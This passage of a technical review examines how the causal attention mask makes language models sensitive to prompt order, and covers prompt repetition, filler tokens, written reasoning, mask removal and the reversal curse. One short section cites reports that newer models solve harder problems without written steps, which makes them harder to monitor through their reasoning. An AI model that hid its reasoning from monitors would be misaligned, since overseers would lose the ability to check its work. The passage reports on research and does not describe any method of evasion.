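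Ok and Lee conclude that training data isn't the main cause, but these tests don't rule it out. Base models are also trained on exams and textbooks in which questions follow passages, so both models in a pair may have learned the same preference. Five examples of the unfamiliar order are also a poor substitute for training on it.

The evidence against forgetting is much stronger. A question-first prompt puts the options in the middle, where models sometimes overlook information. But when Ok and Lee asked models to repeat the options, the models reproduced 94.7% of them exactly in question-first prompts and 93.5% in context-first prompts.

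### Changing what the options can read

Ok and Lee then directly changed how the options receive information from the passage. In context-first prompts, they blocked the options' attention to the passage and left all other attention intact, which lowered average accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%. In question-first prompts, they replaced the options' hidden states in the upper half of the network with states from a context-first run, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage, without changing the model's internals, raised it by 8.2 points.

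The averages hide large differences between the model families, shown here in percentage points:

| Family | Context-first advantage | Loss from blocking | Gain from replaced states | Gain from repeated options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (6 models) | 13.0 | 12.6 | −1.0 | 7.7 |
| Gemma (4 models) | 14.4 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen (11 models) | 15.7 | 40.1 | 9.2 | 7.4 |

Ok and Lee write that blocking lowered performance by 25 to 28 points in every model family, but their results for individual models average to the figures above. The best evidence for their explanation is that, in LLaMA and Gemma, blocking this single route lowered performance about as much as putting the passage last.

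Blocking the options from reading the passage did much more damage in Qwen. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 97.8% to 24.5% on SciQ, yet it scored 93.3% when the question came first, an order in which the options can't read the passage either. The intervention must therefore have disrupted something else, perhaps by cutting the options off from an attention sink near the start of the prompt. The overall loss of 26.8 points is thus an overestimate of how much it matters that the options can read the passage.

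Replacing the states didn't help LLaMA on average. Where it did help, the copied states may already have contained the model's prediction of which option was right, so the gain shows that the final position can use that prediction when it is available. Repeating the options helped all 21 models, but it also puts the options directly before the answer, as in a context-first prompt, so the models' familiarity with that format could explain part of the gain.

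When Ok and Lee asked the models to reason in writing, the difference between the two orders shrank from 14.7 to 7.5 points. The new tokens come after the whole prompt, so they can draw on both the passage and the options. But accuracy fell in both orders, from 69.3% to 58.1% with the context first and from 54.5% to 50.6% with the question first. The scoring had also changed from comparing letter probabilities to reading the model's written answer, so the smaller difference is hard to interpret.

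Gemini 3 Flash is a better test because it wrote its answers in both conditions. Written reasoning raised its question-first accuracy from 75.5% to 90.9% and its context-first accuracy from 87.4% to 92.9%, which reduced the difference from 11.8 to 2.0 points.

### Models with other ways of passing information

If closed routes cause the problem, it should disappear in bidirectional models and persist in other left-to-right models. Ok and Lee's results for other architectures are:

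| Models | Type | Context-first | Question-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (6 models) | Encoder-only | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| Flan-T5 (4 sizes) | Encoder-decoder | 68.0% | 65.7% |
| Dream 7B (2 versions) | Masked diffusion | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| Small Mamba models (5 sizes) | Recurrent | 24.4% | 23.4% |
| FalconMamba 7B (2 versions) | Recurrent | 73.1% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B (LogiQA only) | Hybrid | 66.8% | 46.7% |

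Ok and Lee cite the encoder-only models as support for their explanation, but these models do no better than guessing whether the context comes before or after the question. A model that can't do the task will show no order effect, whatever attention mask it uses. Ok and Lee dismiss the small Mamba models for this reason, and the same objection applies to the encoder-only models.

Flan-T5 and Dream are informative because they can do the task. For Flan-T5, the difference between the two orders averages 2.3 points, falling from 3.5 in the smallest version to 1.4 in the largest. Dream's base version did 0.4 points better with the question first, and its instruction-tuned version did 1.5 points worse. Qwen2.5-7B, a causal model of similar size, scored 81.9% with the context first and 65.5% with the question first. Dream and Flan-T5 also differ from the causal models in their training objective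 and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

FalconMamba's 18.5-point difference shows that the problem isn't specific to attention. Qwen3-Next's loss of 20.1 points comes from LogiQA alone, so it isn't comparable with the average of 14.7. On the same test, Gemini 3 Flash lost 11.7 points and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 13.4.

### When a recurrent model should see the question first

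FalconMamba's result seems to contradict the memory argument by Arora and colleagues, which implies that a recurrent model should do better when the question comes first, because it can then select which facts to keep. But that argument applies when the passage holds more than the model can store. It also assumes that the model recognises the relevant fact as it reads and still has the question available when it answers. Ok and Lee instead assume that the model has to match several options against the passage, and that it does this best while reading the options. Their passages are short, so having less to store may help little, while performance still suffers because the model reads the options before the passage.

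Long lookup tasks come closer to testing the memory argument. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared Mamba, Mamba-2 and a transformer, each with about 8 billion parameters and trained on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. In one test, the models had to find one person's number in a phone book. When the name came only after the phone book, both Mamba models began to make mistakes beyond about 500 tokens, while the transformer's accuracy stayed near 100% up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. The Mamba models' wrong answers often shared several digits with the right number, so they had kept an imprecise version of the entry.

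Giving the name before the phone book made both Mamba models more accurate, as the memory argument predicts. Their accuracy still fell well before the input reached 4,096 tokens and stayed below the transformer's. The late-responding gates that Yarden and colleagues found in Mamba-2 may explain why.

In both studies, the prompt also repeats the request after the phone book, so the improvement Waleffe and colleagues found came from adding an early question. It doesn't show that a question works better before a long text than after it. The improvement is compatible with FalconMamba's poor results, because Ok and Lee's question-first prompts include the question and options only once, before the passage.

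*RWKV* (2023), which introduced a recurrent model of the same name, reports that reordering the prompt raised the 14-billion-parameter version's F1 score from 44.2% to 74.8% on a test of whether one text follows from another. The paper recommends putting the question before the information needed to answer it, because a recurrent model can't look back at earlier text. This is a single example, and the researchers also adapted the instruction to suit the model, so the new order may not account for the whole gain.

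A left-to-right model doesn't necessarily use an early question to interpret the text that follows. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tested this in 16 models with prompts such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is". In all 16, the last letter was easier to read from the word's hidden states after this question than after a neutral opening. But in a follow-up, changing the neutral opening from "The word" to "In the word" altered the word's states as much as the question did, so the apparent benefit could have come from any change in the preceding words. Spelling is a narrow test, and a question may have more effect on how a model reads a passage, but the causal mask allows such an effect without guaranteeing it.

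### The order of documents in multi-hop questions

Order also matters within the context. A multi-hop question needs facts from several documents. For example, one document may name a film's director and another may give the director's birthplace. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, tested the effect of document order on MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four documents out of as many as 20. They arranged the relevant documents in the order of the reasoning steps, in reverse, or as in the original data.

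They tested eight Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models before and after fine-tuning on about 20,000 MuSiQue questions. In one version of the fine-tuning, they replaced the causal mask with a prefix mask. They also tested five sizes of Flan-T5 without further training. Averaged over the models in each group, the results were:

| Models | Accuracy in original order | Change in reasoning order | Change in reverse order |
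|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only, immediate answer | 23.5% | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Decoder-only, written reasoning | 28.0% | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Decoder-only, fine-tuned | 49.4% | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| Decoder-only, fine-tuned with prefix mask | 52.6% | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Flan-T5 | 38.4% | +1.6 | −1.6 |

Before fine-tuning, document order made little consistent difference. Afterwards, all eight models did best with documents in reasoning order, although the fine-tuning documents were not in that order. In every model, the prefix mask raised accuracy, by 0.5 to 7.8 points, and reduced the difference between reasoning order and reverse order. Models with and without the prefix mask were trained on the same questions, so this is good evidence that the causal mask causes part of the order effect.

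Causal attention can't be the only reason the order matters, because Flan-T5's encoder is bidirectional and four of its five sizes still gained or lost about two points when the order changed. Other encoder-decoder models showed no such pattern, so Huang and colleagues attribute it to Flan-T5's training data.

The causal mask doesn't obviously favour reasoning order either. If the document about the film comes first, the model's representation of the birthplace document can include the fact that this person directed the film. If the birthplace document comes first, the representation of the director's name in the film document can include the birthplace, which is the answer. A model may just have learned to use one of these routes better.

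Small average effects can also hide large effects on individual questions. Huang and colleagues shuffled the documents 20 times for each question and kept the answer from the order in which Qwen2.5-7B gave the most attention to a single document. This raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%. Increasing the distance between relevant documents generally lowered accuracy, especially in models without fine-tuning.

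Many correct answers didn't require the full chain of documents. Huang and colleagues removed the first relevant document from questions where Qwen2.5-7B didn't already know the missing fact. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 36.2% on two-step questions, but only from 57.7% to 54.4% on three-step questions, and rose slightly on four-step questions. The order of the steps matters less if a model can guess the answer without following all of them.

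### The order of premises

The order of premises doesn't change what follows from them, but it can change whether a model finds the conclusion. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave models facts and rules such as "If A then B" and "If B then C", and asked for a step-by-step proof. With 12 rules, all of them needed, the models produced the following shares of fully valid proofs:

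| Model | Proof order | Shuffled | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The models tended to apply rules in the order in which they appeared. When the next rule wasn't applicable yet, they often invented the fact it needed. Chen and colleagues leave open whether this comes from the left-to-right design or from reasoning habits in the training data. The left-to-right design didn't prevent the models from using later rules, because they read the whole list before writing their proofs. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4-turbo did slightly better with reversed rules than with shuffled ones, while PaLM 2-L did worse.

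Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. These losses probably overstate the effect of a typical reordering, because the researchers chose the new orders partly with a program that tried alternatives until a model failed.

Newer studies give mixed results. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described a line of people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked models about the two people at its ends. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of four GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models by at most 1.4 points. Reshuffling them and also rewriting them in the form "Bob is behind Amy" lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by a further 9.1 and 11.2 points. But the statements were already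 in random order before the reshuffling, so the experiment doesn't test whether proof order helps. Written reasoning made a much larger difference. With lines of 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4's accuracy averaged 77.1% without it and 99.9% at the highest reasoning setting.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) is a closer successor to *Premise Order Matters*. It compared a structured order of logical clauses with a random one. The order significantly affected the performance of reasoning models on every type of problem tested, so written reasoning doesn't remove order effects in general. Shuffling the clauses helped on one type, possibly because it separated related clauses that had formed a misleading pattern.

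Which order works better also varies between models. According to *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), putting the specific premise before the general one raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy on one kind of inference from 0% to about 80%, while GPT-4 Turbo got worse. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises significantly reduced human-like fallacies in most of the models it tested. People show a similar effect, so it is plausible that models learned some of their order preferences from human writing.

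A model can also answer correctly in every order while representing the orders differently. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 models problems such as finding G(F(3)) from a list that includes F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2. Each of 100 problems appeared in 50 orders. Tao averaged the hidden states over each prompt and measured how distinct the orders were, relative to the variation between problems. More accurate models separated the orders more clearly, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86. For three-step problems, the relationship was no longer statistically clear after Tao controlled for model size. The correlation doesn't show that separating the orders helps a model reason.

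### The order of answer options

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also affects accuracy. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) and Zheng and colleagues (2024) both found large changes when they rearranged the options.

In Ok and Lee's experiments, the penalty for putting the passage last depended on the position of the right answer. It was 22.4 points when the answer was A, 20.5 for B, 19.2 for C and 9.9 for D. They suggest that the penalty is smallest for D because D is closest to the passage, but a causal mask prevents all four options from attending to the passage. Only D can attend to all the other options, so its hidden state may support a better comparison. A model that tends to choose D when its predictions are uncertain would produce the same pattern. Relabelling the options without moving them would help to separate a preference for the letter from an effect of position.

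## Repeating the prompt, reasoning in writing and changing the mask

A causal model can't pass information from later text back to earlier positions, but it can use new positions at the end of the text. A user can add a second copy of the prompt or meaningless filler there, and the model can write out its reasoning. Changing the mask needs no extra positions but usually requires further training.

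### What a second copy can read

Suppose the prompt contains "The bass swam away" three times in a row. Under a causal mask, each word can read the following:

| Reading word | In copy 1 | In copy 2 | In copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In copy 1 | Itself and earlier words | Nothing | Nothing |
| In copy 2 | Every word | Itself and earlier words | Nothing |
| In copy 3 | Every word | Every word | Itself and earlier words |

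Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, divide the attention weights into blocks in this way. With $k$ copies, $k(k+1)/2$ blocks contain some attention, and $k(k-1)/2$ of those cover every word. The share of full blocks is

$$\frac{k-1}{k+1}$$

which is a third for two copies and three fifths for four. They argue that attention therefore gets closer to being fully bidirectional with each copy.

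One full copy of the prompt is enough to give each word in the next copy access to every word. In copy 2, "bass" can attend to "swam" in copy 1 from the first layer on, so its state can reflect the fish meaning. Further copies improve the states that a word can attend to. For example, "The" in copy 3 can attend to the second "bass", whose state reflects "swam", while "The" in copy 2 can attend only to the first "bass", whose state doesn't.

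### How many copies match an encoder

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a causal decoder can exactly reproduce the outputs of any bidirectional encoder with the same number of layers if enough blank tokens follow the text. For $l$ layers and a text of $n$ tokens, $l \times n$ blanks are enough. The decoder treats them as $l$ blocks of $n$ tokens, and each block attends only to the block before it, one layer down.

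To match a two-layer encoder on "The bass swam away", the decoder needs eight blanks. In layer 1, the first four blanks read all four words and compute the encoder's first-layer states. In layer 2, the last four read those states and compute the encoder's final ones. Each blank also needs the vector of the word it stands for, and the short proof doesn't spell out how it gets it. Real copies of the text already contain the words. With copies instead of blanks, the same construction needs $l+1$ copies in total to match an encoder with $l$ layers, so two copies can match a one-layer encoder, but a 64-layer encoder would take 65.

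The lemma uses an idealised form of attention that puts all its weight on the best matches. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but a model trained on ordinary text may not have learned them.

Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, found a simple task that requires the extra space. The input is a shuffled list, such as "swam The bass", with each word's original place (3, 1, 2), and the model has to restore the order. The first slot should end up containing "The", but a causal mask prevents it from reading the second slot, where "The" is. They proved that a causal decoder made only of attention layers can't restore the order within its hidden states, however many layers it has. Two layers are enough without the mask, or with one blank "scratch token" per item after the input. In their experiments, removing the mask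 raised accuracy from chance to nearly perfect.

This impossibility applies to a single pass over the input. When a decoder writes out the restored list, each word takes a new position after the whole input, so the theorem doesn't rule out a correct written answer.

### Tests of prompt repetition

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, with the whole prompt written twice. In February and March 2025, they ran five standard benchmarks and two list tasks of their own. Three of the benchmarks had two versions, one with the answer options before the question and one with them after. With reasoning off, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of the 70 combinations of model and test and significantly lowered it in none. Their threshold for significance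 was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant differences, split between gains and losses.

The gains were larger when the options came before the question, as expected if access to the question improves the options' states. The largest reported gain was on a task that listed 50 names and then asked, "What's the 25th name?" Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 21.3% of these questions correctly with one copy of the prompt and 97.3% with two. When the model processes each name in the second copy, it can attend to the question in the first. Three copies often did much better than two on the list tasks.

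As a control, they replaced the second copy with full stops, followed by an instruction to ignore them and answer the question. This didn't improve accuracy, so a longer input wasn't enough to produce the gains.

When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt led to 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. They expected this, because written reasoning often begins by restating parts of the prompt. Five wins and one loss in 28 tests are only weak evidence that repetition still helps.

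In other tests, repetition sometimes lowered accuracy. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried full repetition on MMLU with three small models. Accuracy fell from 62.5% to 60.3% in Qwen 2.5-3B and from 74.0% to 72.9% in Gemma 4-E4B, but rose from 54.1% to 54.8% in Llama 3.2-3B. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test of reasoning in 43 languages, repetition helped a GPT model without reasoning but not Claude Haiku.

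### Why full stops failed and other filler works

Full stops after a prompt can attend to all of it, so the failed control seems to conflict with the lemma. One explanation is that a model has to learn to copy useful information into empty positions, whereas a repeated word already has a meaning and a familiar role. Consistent with this, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens on common benchmarks, although small transformers could learn to use them with special training.

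Newer models can use filler without such training. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), gave models 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems and required an immediate numerical answer. In some runs the prompt contained the problem five times, and in others the numbers from 1 to 300 followed a single copy. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

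| Model | Accuracy with one copy | Change with five copies | Change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.2% | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | +4.2 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | +4.0 | +2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | +6.0 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% | +6.6 | +7.2 |

(Gemini 3 Pro scored 46.1% without filler in the runs used for the last column.) For the two strongest models in the table, adding meaningless numbers worked about as well as adding four more copies of the problem, so their gain on these problems came mostly from the extra positions and not from rereading the words. GPT-4o gained from neither, although it improved in the tests by Leviathan and colleagues. A second copy may help a model find or compare information without helping it calculate.

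The wording of the prompt doesn't explain the gain from filler in Opus 4.5. When Greenblatt announced filler but left it out, accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as without the announcement. Calling the numbers "distractor tokens" didn't reduce the gain. But filler is less reliable than repetition. On generated arithmetic problems, ten copies of the problem raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 68.3%, while filler that counted to 100 lowered it to 31.8%.

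*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what happens inside DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 at the filler positions. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0%. Leviathan and colleagues had found no benefit from full stops as filler in a set of models that included DeepSeek V3, so whether filler helps depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model. Brauer and colleagues' prompts contained solved examples with filler, which may have helped the model use it.

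Filler before the question didn't help, as expected, because the causal mask prevents those tokens from attending to the question. When the filler came after the question, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 shifted much of its attention from the question to the filler tokens, which attended to the question themselves. In one middle layer, attention to the question fell from 15.8% to 3–4%, and the filler received 13–18%.

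The filler positions also contained intermediate results. When a question asked for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, the first number was easiest to read from the early filler positions and the second from later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts without adding them.

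To test whether the model used this content, Brauer and colleagues replaced the cached keys and values of 100 filler dots with those from another problem. The two problems added the same number to different facts. The model then gave the other problem's answer in 13% of cases, and that answer's average rank among the candidates rose from 96th to 11th. So the filler's content affects the answer, but replacing it usually isn't enough to make the model give the other problem's answer.

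### The cost of repetition

Repeating the prompt adds little waiting time for most prompts, because the model processes the prompt in parallel and writes no extra tokens. Leviathan and colleagues measured higher latency only for Claude models with very long prompts. But the KV cache doubles, and attention over the prompt takes about four times as many comparisons.

PartRep, by Widjaja and colleagues, reduces the extra processing by repeating only the tokens that were hardest to predict from the text before them. They assume that the surrounding words already convey most of what a predictable token adds. A small network estimates from a middle layer how hard each token was to predict, which avoids a full extra pass through the model. PartRep then appends the hardest 15% after the phrase "Pay attention to these key tokens". The last token of the prompt is the least useful one to repeat, because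 it could already attend to the whole prompt.

For Qwen 2.5-3B, the average results over seven benchmarks were:

| Method | Accuracy | Cache, compared with one copy | Prompt computation, compared with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 66.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two copies | 68.5% | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| Two copies, first one discarded | 64.4% | 1.00 | 2.03 |
| PartRep | 68.3% | 1.19 | 1.60 |

PartRep thus keeps most of the gain from full repetition while using 59.4% of its cache and 79.0% of its prompt computation. It avoided the loss on MMLU, where it scored 63.2%. On RULER texts of 16,000 tokens, full repetition left accuracy unchanged at 72.3%, and a version of PartRep that repeated more tokens reached 73.2%. The small network must be trained separately for each language model.

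In the third row, the first copy's cache is discarded before the model writes the answer, to test whether the second copy's states contain everything the model needs. Accuracy fell below that of a single copy, and on school mathematics it dropped from 87.3% to 76.6%. The model may still need details from the first copy, but discarding it also removes the start of the text, where attention sinks usually form, so either loss could explain the drop.

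Users can also repeat part of a prompt by hand, as Ok and Lee did with the answer options. Arora and colleagues' tests showed that repetition takes less compute in recurrent models than in transformers.

### Written reasoning as new positions

Each token of written reasoning can attend to the whole prompt, whatever the order of its parts. This helps explain why reasoning restored nearly all the performance Gemini 3 Flash lost when the question came first. Filler tokens can also attend to the whole prompt, but only a token the model writes can carry a result from the top layer back to the first.

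A model that writes "Ball under cup 3" can therefore start its next update from that text. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) describes filler tokens as adding parallel computation and written reasoning as adding sequential computation. In its experiments, two-layer causal models learned parity with blank filler tokens but apparently couldn't without them. Parity needs only a fixed number of parallel stages, so extra parallel computation can be enough.

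Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of blank tokens (such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ for a text of $n$ tokens) solve exactly the problems in TC0. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, blanks can't replace written reasoning on some problems that need a growing number of stages, such as tracking the order of five items through a series of rearrangements of any length. Writing down the order after each step lets the model solve this problem, because it then has to apply only one rearrangement per pass.

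Brauer and colleagues observed the difference in DeepSeek V3. They tested it on 500 systems of equations with no filler, with 25 dots and with written steps. With dots, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as in an immediate answer, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Filler thus extended the model's usual single pass rather than producing a hidden version of written reasoning.

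A model can copy the prompt into its written reasoning, but more copying isn't always better. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) examined DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning on mathematics problems in texts of 64,000 tokens, and measured the share of ten-token sequences in the reasoning that also occurred in the prompt. Accuracy was 55–64% when this share was below 0.4. At higher shares, accuracy fell to 11% and eventually to zero, while the reasoning grew to over 58,000 tokens. The pattern also held among problems that needed the same number of steps. A model that is already struggling may copy more, so the correlation doesn't prove that copying caused the errors. But it suggests that reasoning models don't benefit from restating a long prompt in full.

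### Harder problems without written steps

Recent models need written steps less often. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on tests of frontier models. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written steps. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

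These times measure how hard a problem is for people, not how many sequential steps the model performed. The model could recall a familiar result or do in parallel what a student does in sequence. Astra also reuses some of its layers, which gives each position more rounds of computation. According to the commentary *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says Astra's improvement came from greater general capability, not from the reuse.

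### Removing the mask

Bidirectional attention over the prompt gives every word access to the rest without a second copy. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each attention head in each layer has to make the following number of comparisons:

| Method | Tokens in the cache | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, one copy | 1,000 | 500,500 |
| Causal mask, two copies | 2,000 | 2,001,000 |
| Bidirectional over the prompt | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

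Bidirectional attention needs half as many comparisons and half as much cache as repeating the prompt. It also improves the states at every layer, which repetition does only partly. Switching a causally trained model to bidirectional attention is difficult because the model has learned to work with states that contain no information from later tokens. Models can adapt with fine-tuning, after which a prefix mask helped all eight decoders that Huang and colleagues tested on multi-hop questions.

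Kukić and colleagues compared repetition with mask removal on sequence labelling, in which a model labels individual words, for instance as part of a person's name. A causal model has to label each word without the text that follows, unless it takes the labels from a later copy. They fine-tuned seven decoders on four English datasets, either with extra copies of each text, with the mask removed from the middle third of the layers, or with the mask removed everywhere. Average F1 scores for five of the models were:

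| Model | Repetition | No mask in the middle layers | No mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79.7 | 76.6 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 79.7 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 82.8 | 81.8 | 79.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 82.6 | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8 | 83.4 | 83.3 |

Repetition had the highest average in all seven models, and with it each model also beat RoBERTa, a much smaller encoder, which scored 78.5. But its advantage over mask removal was clear only in some models, and for Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B it was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Each model's repetition score is also the best from several numbers of copies, while mask removal had only two settings. Kukić and colleagues acknowledge that trying other sets of layers would probably narrow the gap. Fine-tuning was also short compared with the causal pretraining, so these results don't show that repetition is better than using bidirectional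 attention from the start of training.

The first extra copy brought the largest gain, and most models improved further with two or four extra copies. By contrast, Springer and colleagues showed in 2024 that a second copy improved embeddings of whole texts, but further copies didn't help. Kukić and colleagues suggest that a single vector for a whole text benefits less from extra copies because later tokens already have access to most of the text. Their models were also fine-tuned with repeated text, so they could learn to use the extra copies.

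Stopping at an intermediate layer can offset the extra time needed to process repeated text. Mistral-7B processed three copies of a text through 24 of its 32 layers in about the time it needed for one copy through all 32, and its F1 scores were close to those of the full model.

Other methods keep the causal mask but supply information about later text separately. Kukić and colleagues describe Causal2Vec, which uses an encoder to summarise the text in a single vector and places it before the decoder's input. Every position can then attend to the summary, but this adds one token and a pass through the encoder. A single vector also can't give each word the same detailed access to later text as a second copy or a bidirectional mask.

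In a long conversation, repeating the prompt has a practical advantage over a fully bidirectional mask, because the model can reuse the stored states of earlier messages when a new one arrives.

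## Facts learned in one direction and asked in the other

When a model has to recall a fact from training, the direction in which the training text stated it matters. A model that has learned sentences of the form "A is B" often can't produce A when a prompt supplies B. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure. Repeating a prompt or changing its attention mask can't supply a fact that the model has to recall from training.

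They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for instance that Uriah Hawthorne composed a work called *Abyssal Melodies*. Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, then gave the following shares of correct answers:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
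|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When a question reversed a fact from training, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models, more data and additional facts stated in both orders didn't help. But the models could reverse a fact stated in the prompt, where attention can use either half of the sentence to find the other.

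GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because Berglund and colleagues couldn't check how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data.

### What next-token prediction trains

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, explain the failure with a text of two tokens. Next-token prediction minimises

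$$-\log p(x_1) - \log p(x_2 \mid x_1)$$

and neither term contains $p(x_1 \mid x_2)$, the probability that a reversed question asks for. In a consistent set of probabilities, the forward ones would determine it:

$$p(x_1 \mid x_2) = \frac{p(x_1)\, p(x_2 \mid x_1)}{p(x_2)}$$

Suppose a name begins 1% of texts, a certain description follows it 90% of the time, and that description is the second token in 3% of all texts. The probability of the name given the description is then 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.03, or 30%. A language model computes its answer directly from the description instead of doing this calculation, and no training example has corrected that answer.

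A model that has learned to predict a description from a name also contains the information needed to find the name from the description. In principle, a user could try every known name and see which one makes the description most likely, but a single pass through the layers doesn't carry out this search.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may change the network's representation of A to include information about B, because this helps to predict B. That training step doesn't reward changing the representation of B. Experiments in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) fit this account. A 24-layer causal model learned its training facts almost perfectly, but did no better than a uniform guess when asked for them in reverse.

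More data doesn't remove the reversal curse either. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because word frequencies follow Zipf's law and so most items are rare. A rare fact may well appear in only one order.

### Is the mask or the objective responsible?

Early comparisons changed both the attention and the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, answered about 80% of reversed questions correctly, while Llama answered none correctly. Fine-tuning Llama with bidirectional attention and a new objective raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

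Kitouni and colleagues came closer to separating the two. Their models learned pairs of keys and values, each several tokens long, and had to produce either from the other:

| Training | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with token-by-token reversed copies added | 100% | 0% |
| Masked-token prediction at a fixed rate | 21% | 22% |
| Masked-token prediction at rates from 0 to 1 | 100% | 100% |

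They used a different architecture for each objective, but report consistent results with a single architecture. The third row shows that bidirectional attention isn't enough. If training hides 15% of tokens at random, a two-token name is fully hidden only about 2% of the time. Usually, when the model has to restore part of the name, it can see the rest.

The second row fails for a different reason. Reversing every token teaches the model to write "Hawthorne Uriah", which isn't the answer to any question. Golovneva and colleagues instead reverse the text but keep names and other chosen phrases intact, which helps a causal model considerably. Reversal can also mislead a model, because "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. In a test with one-way relations, Kitouni and colleagues found that reversing the order of the entities led to false inferences in 44% of cases. Marking the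 reversed text with extra tokens eliminated these errors.

The benefit of variable-rate masking was much smaller on natural text. Kitouni and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on Wikipedia passages and tested them on facts from those passages. The masked model answered 7.9% of reversed questions correctly, compared with 4.3% for the next-token model. On forward questions, the next-token model scored 14% and the masked model 11%.

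A causal model can also learn from masked text. *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) trained causal models to reproduce a text that follows a copy of it with blanks. If the text is "A is B" and the copy is "[blank] is B", the model can use the B in the copy when it predicts A, much as with a repeated prompt. This training made causal models resistant to the reversal curse.

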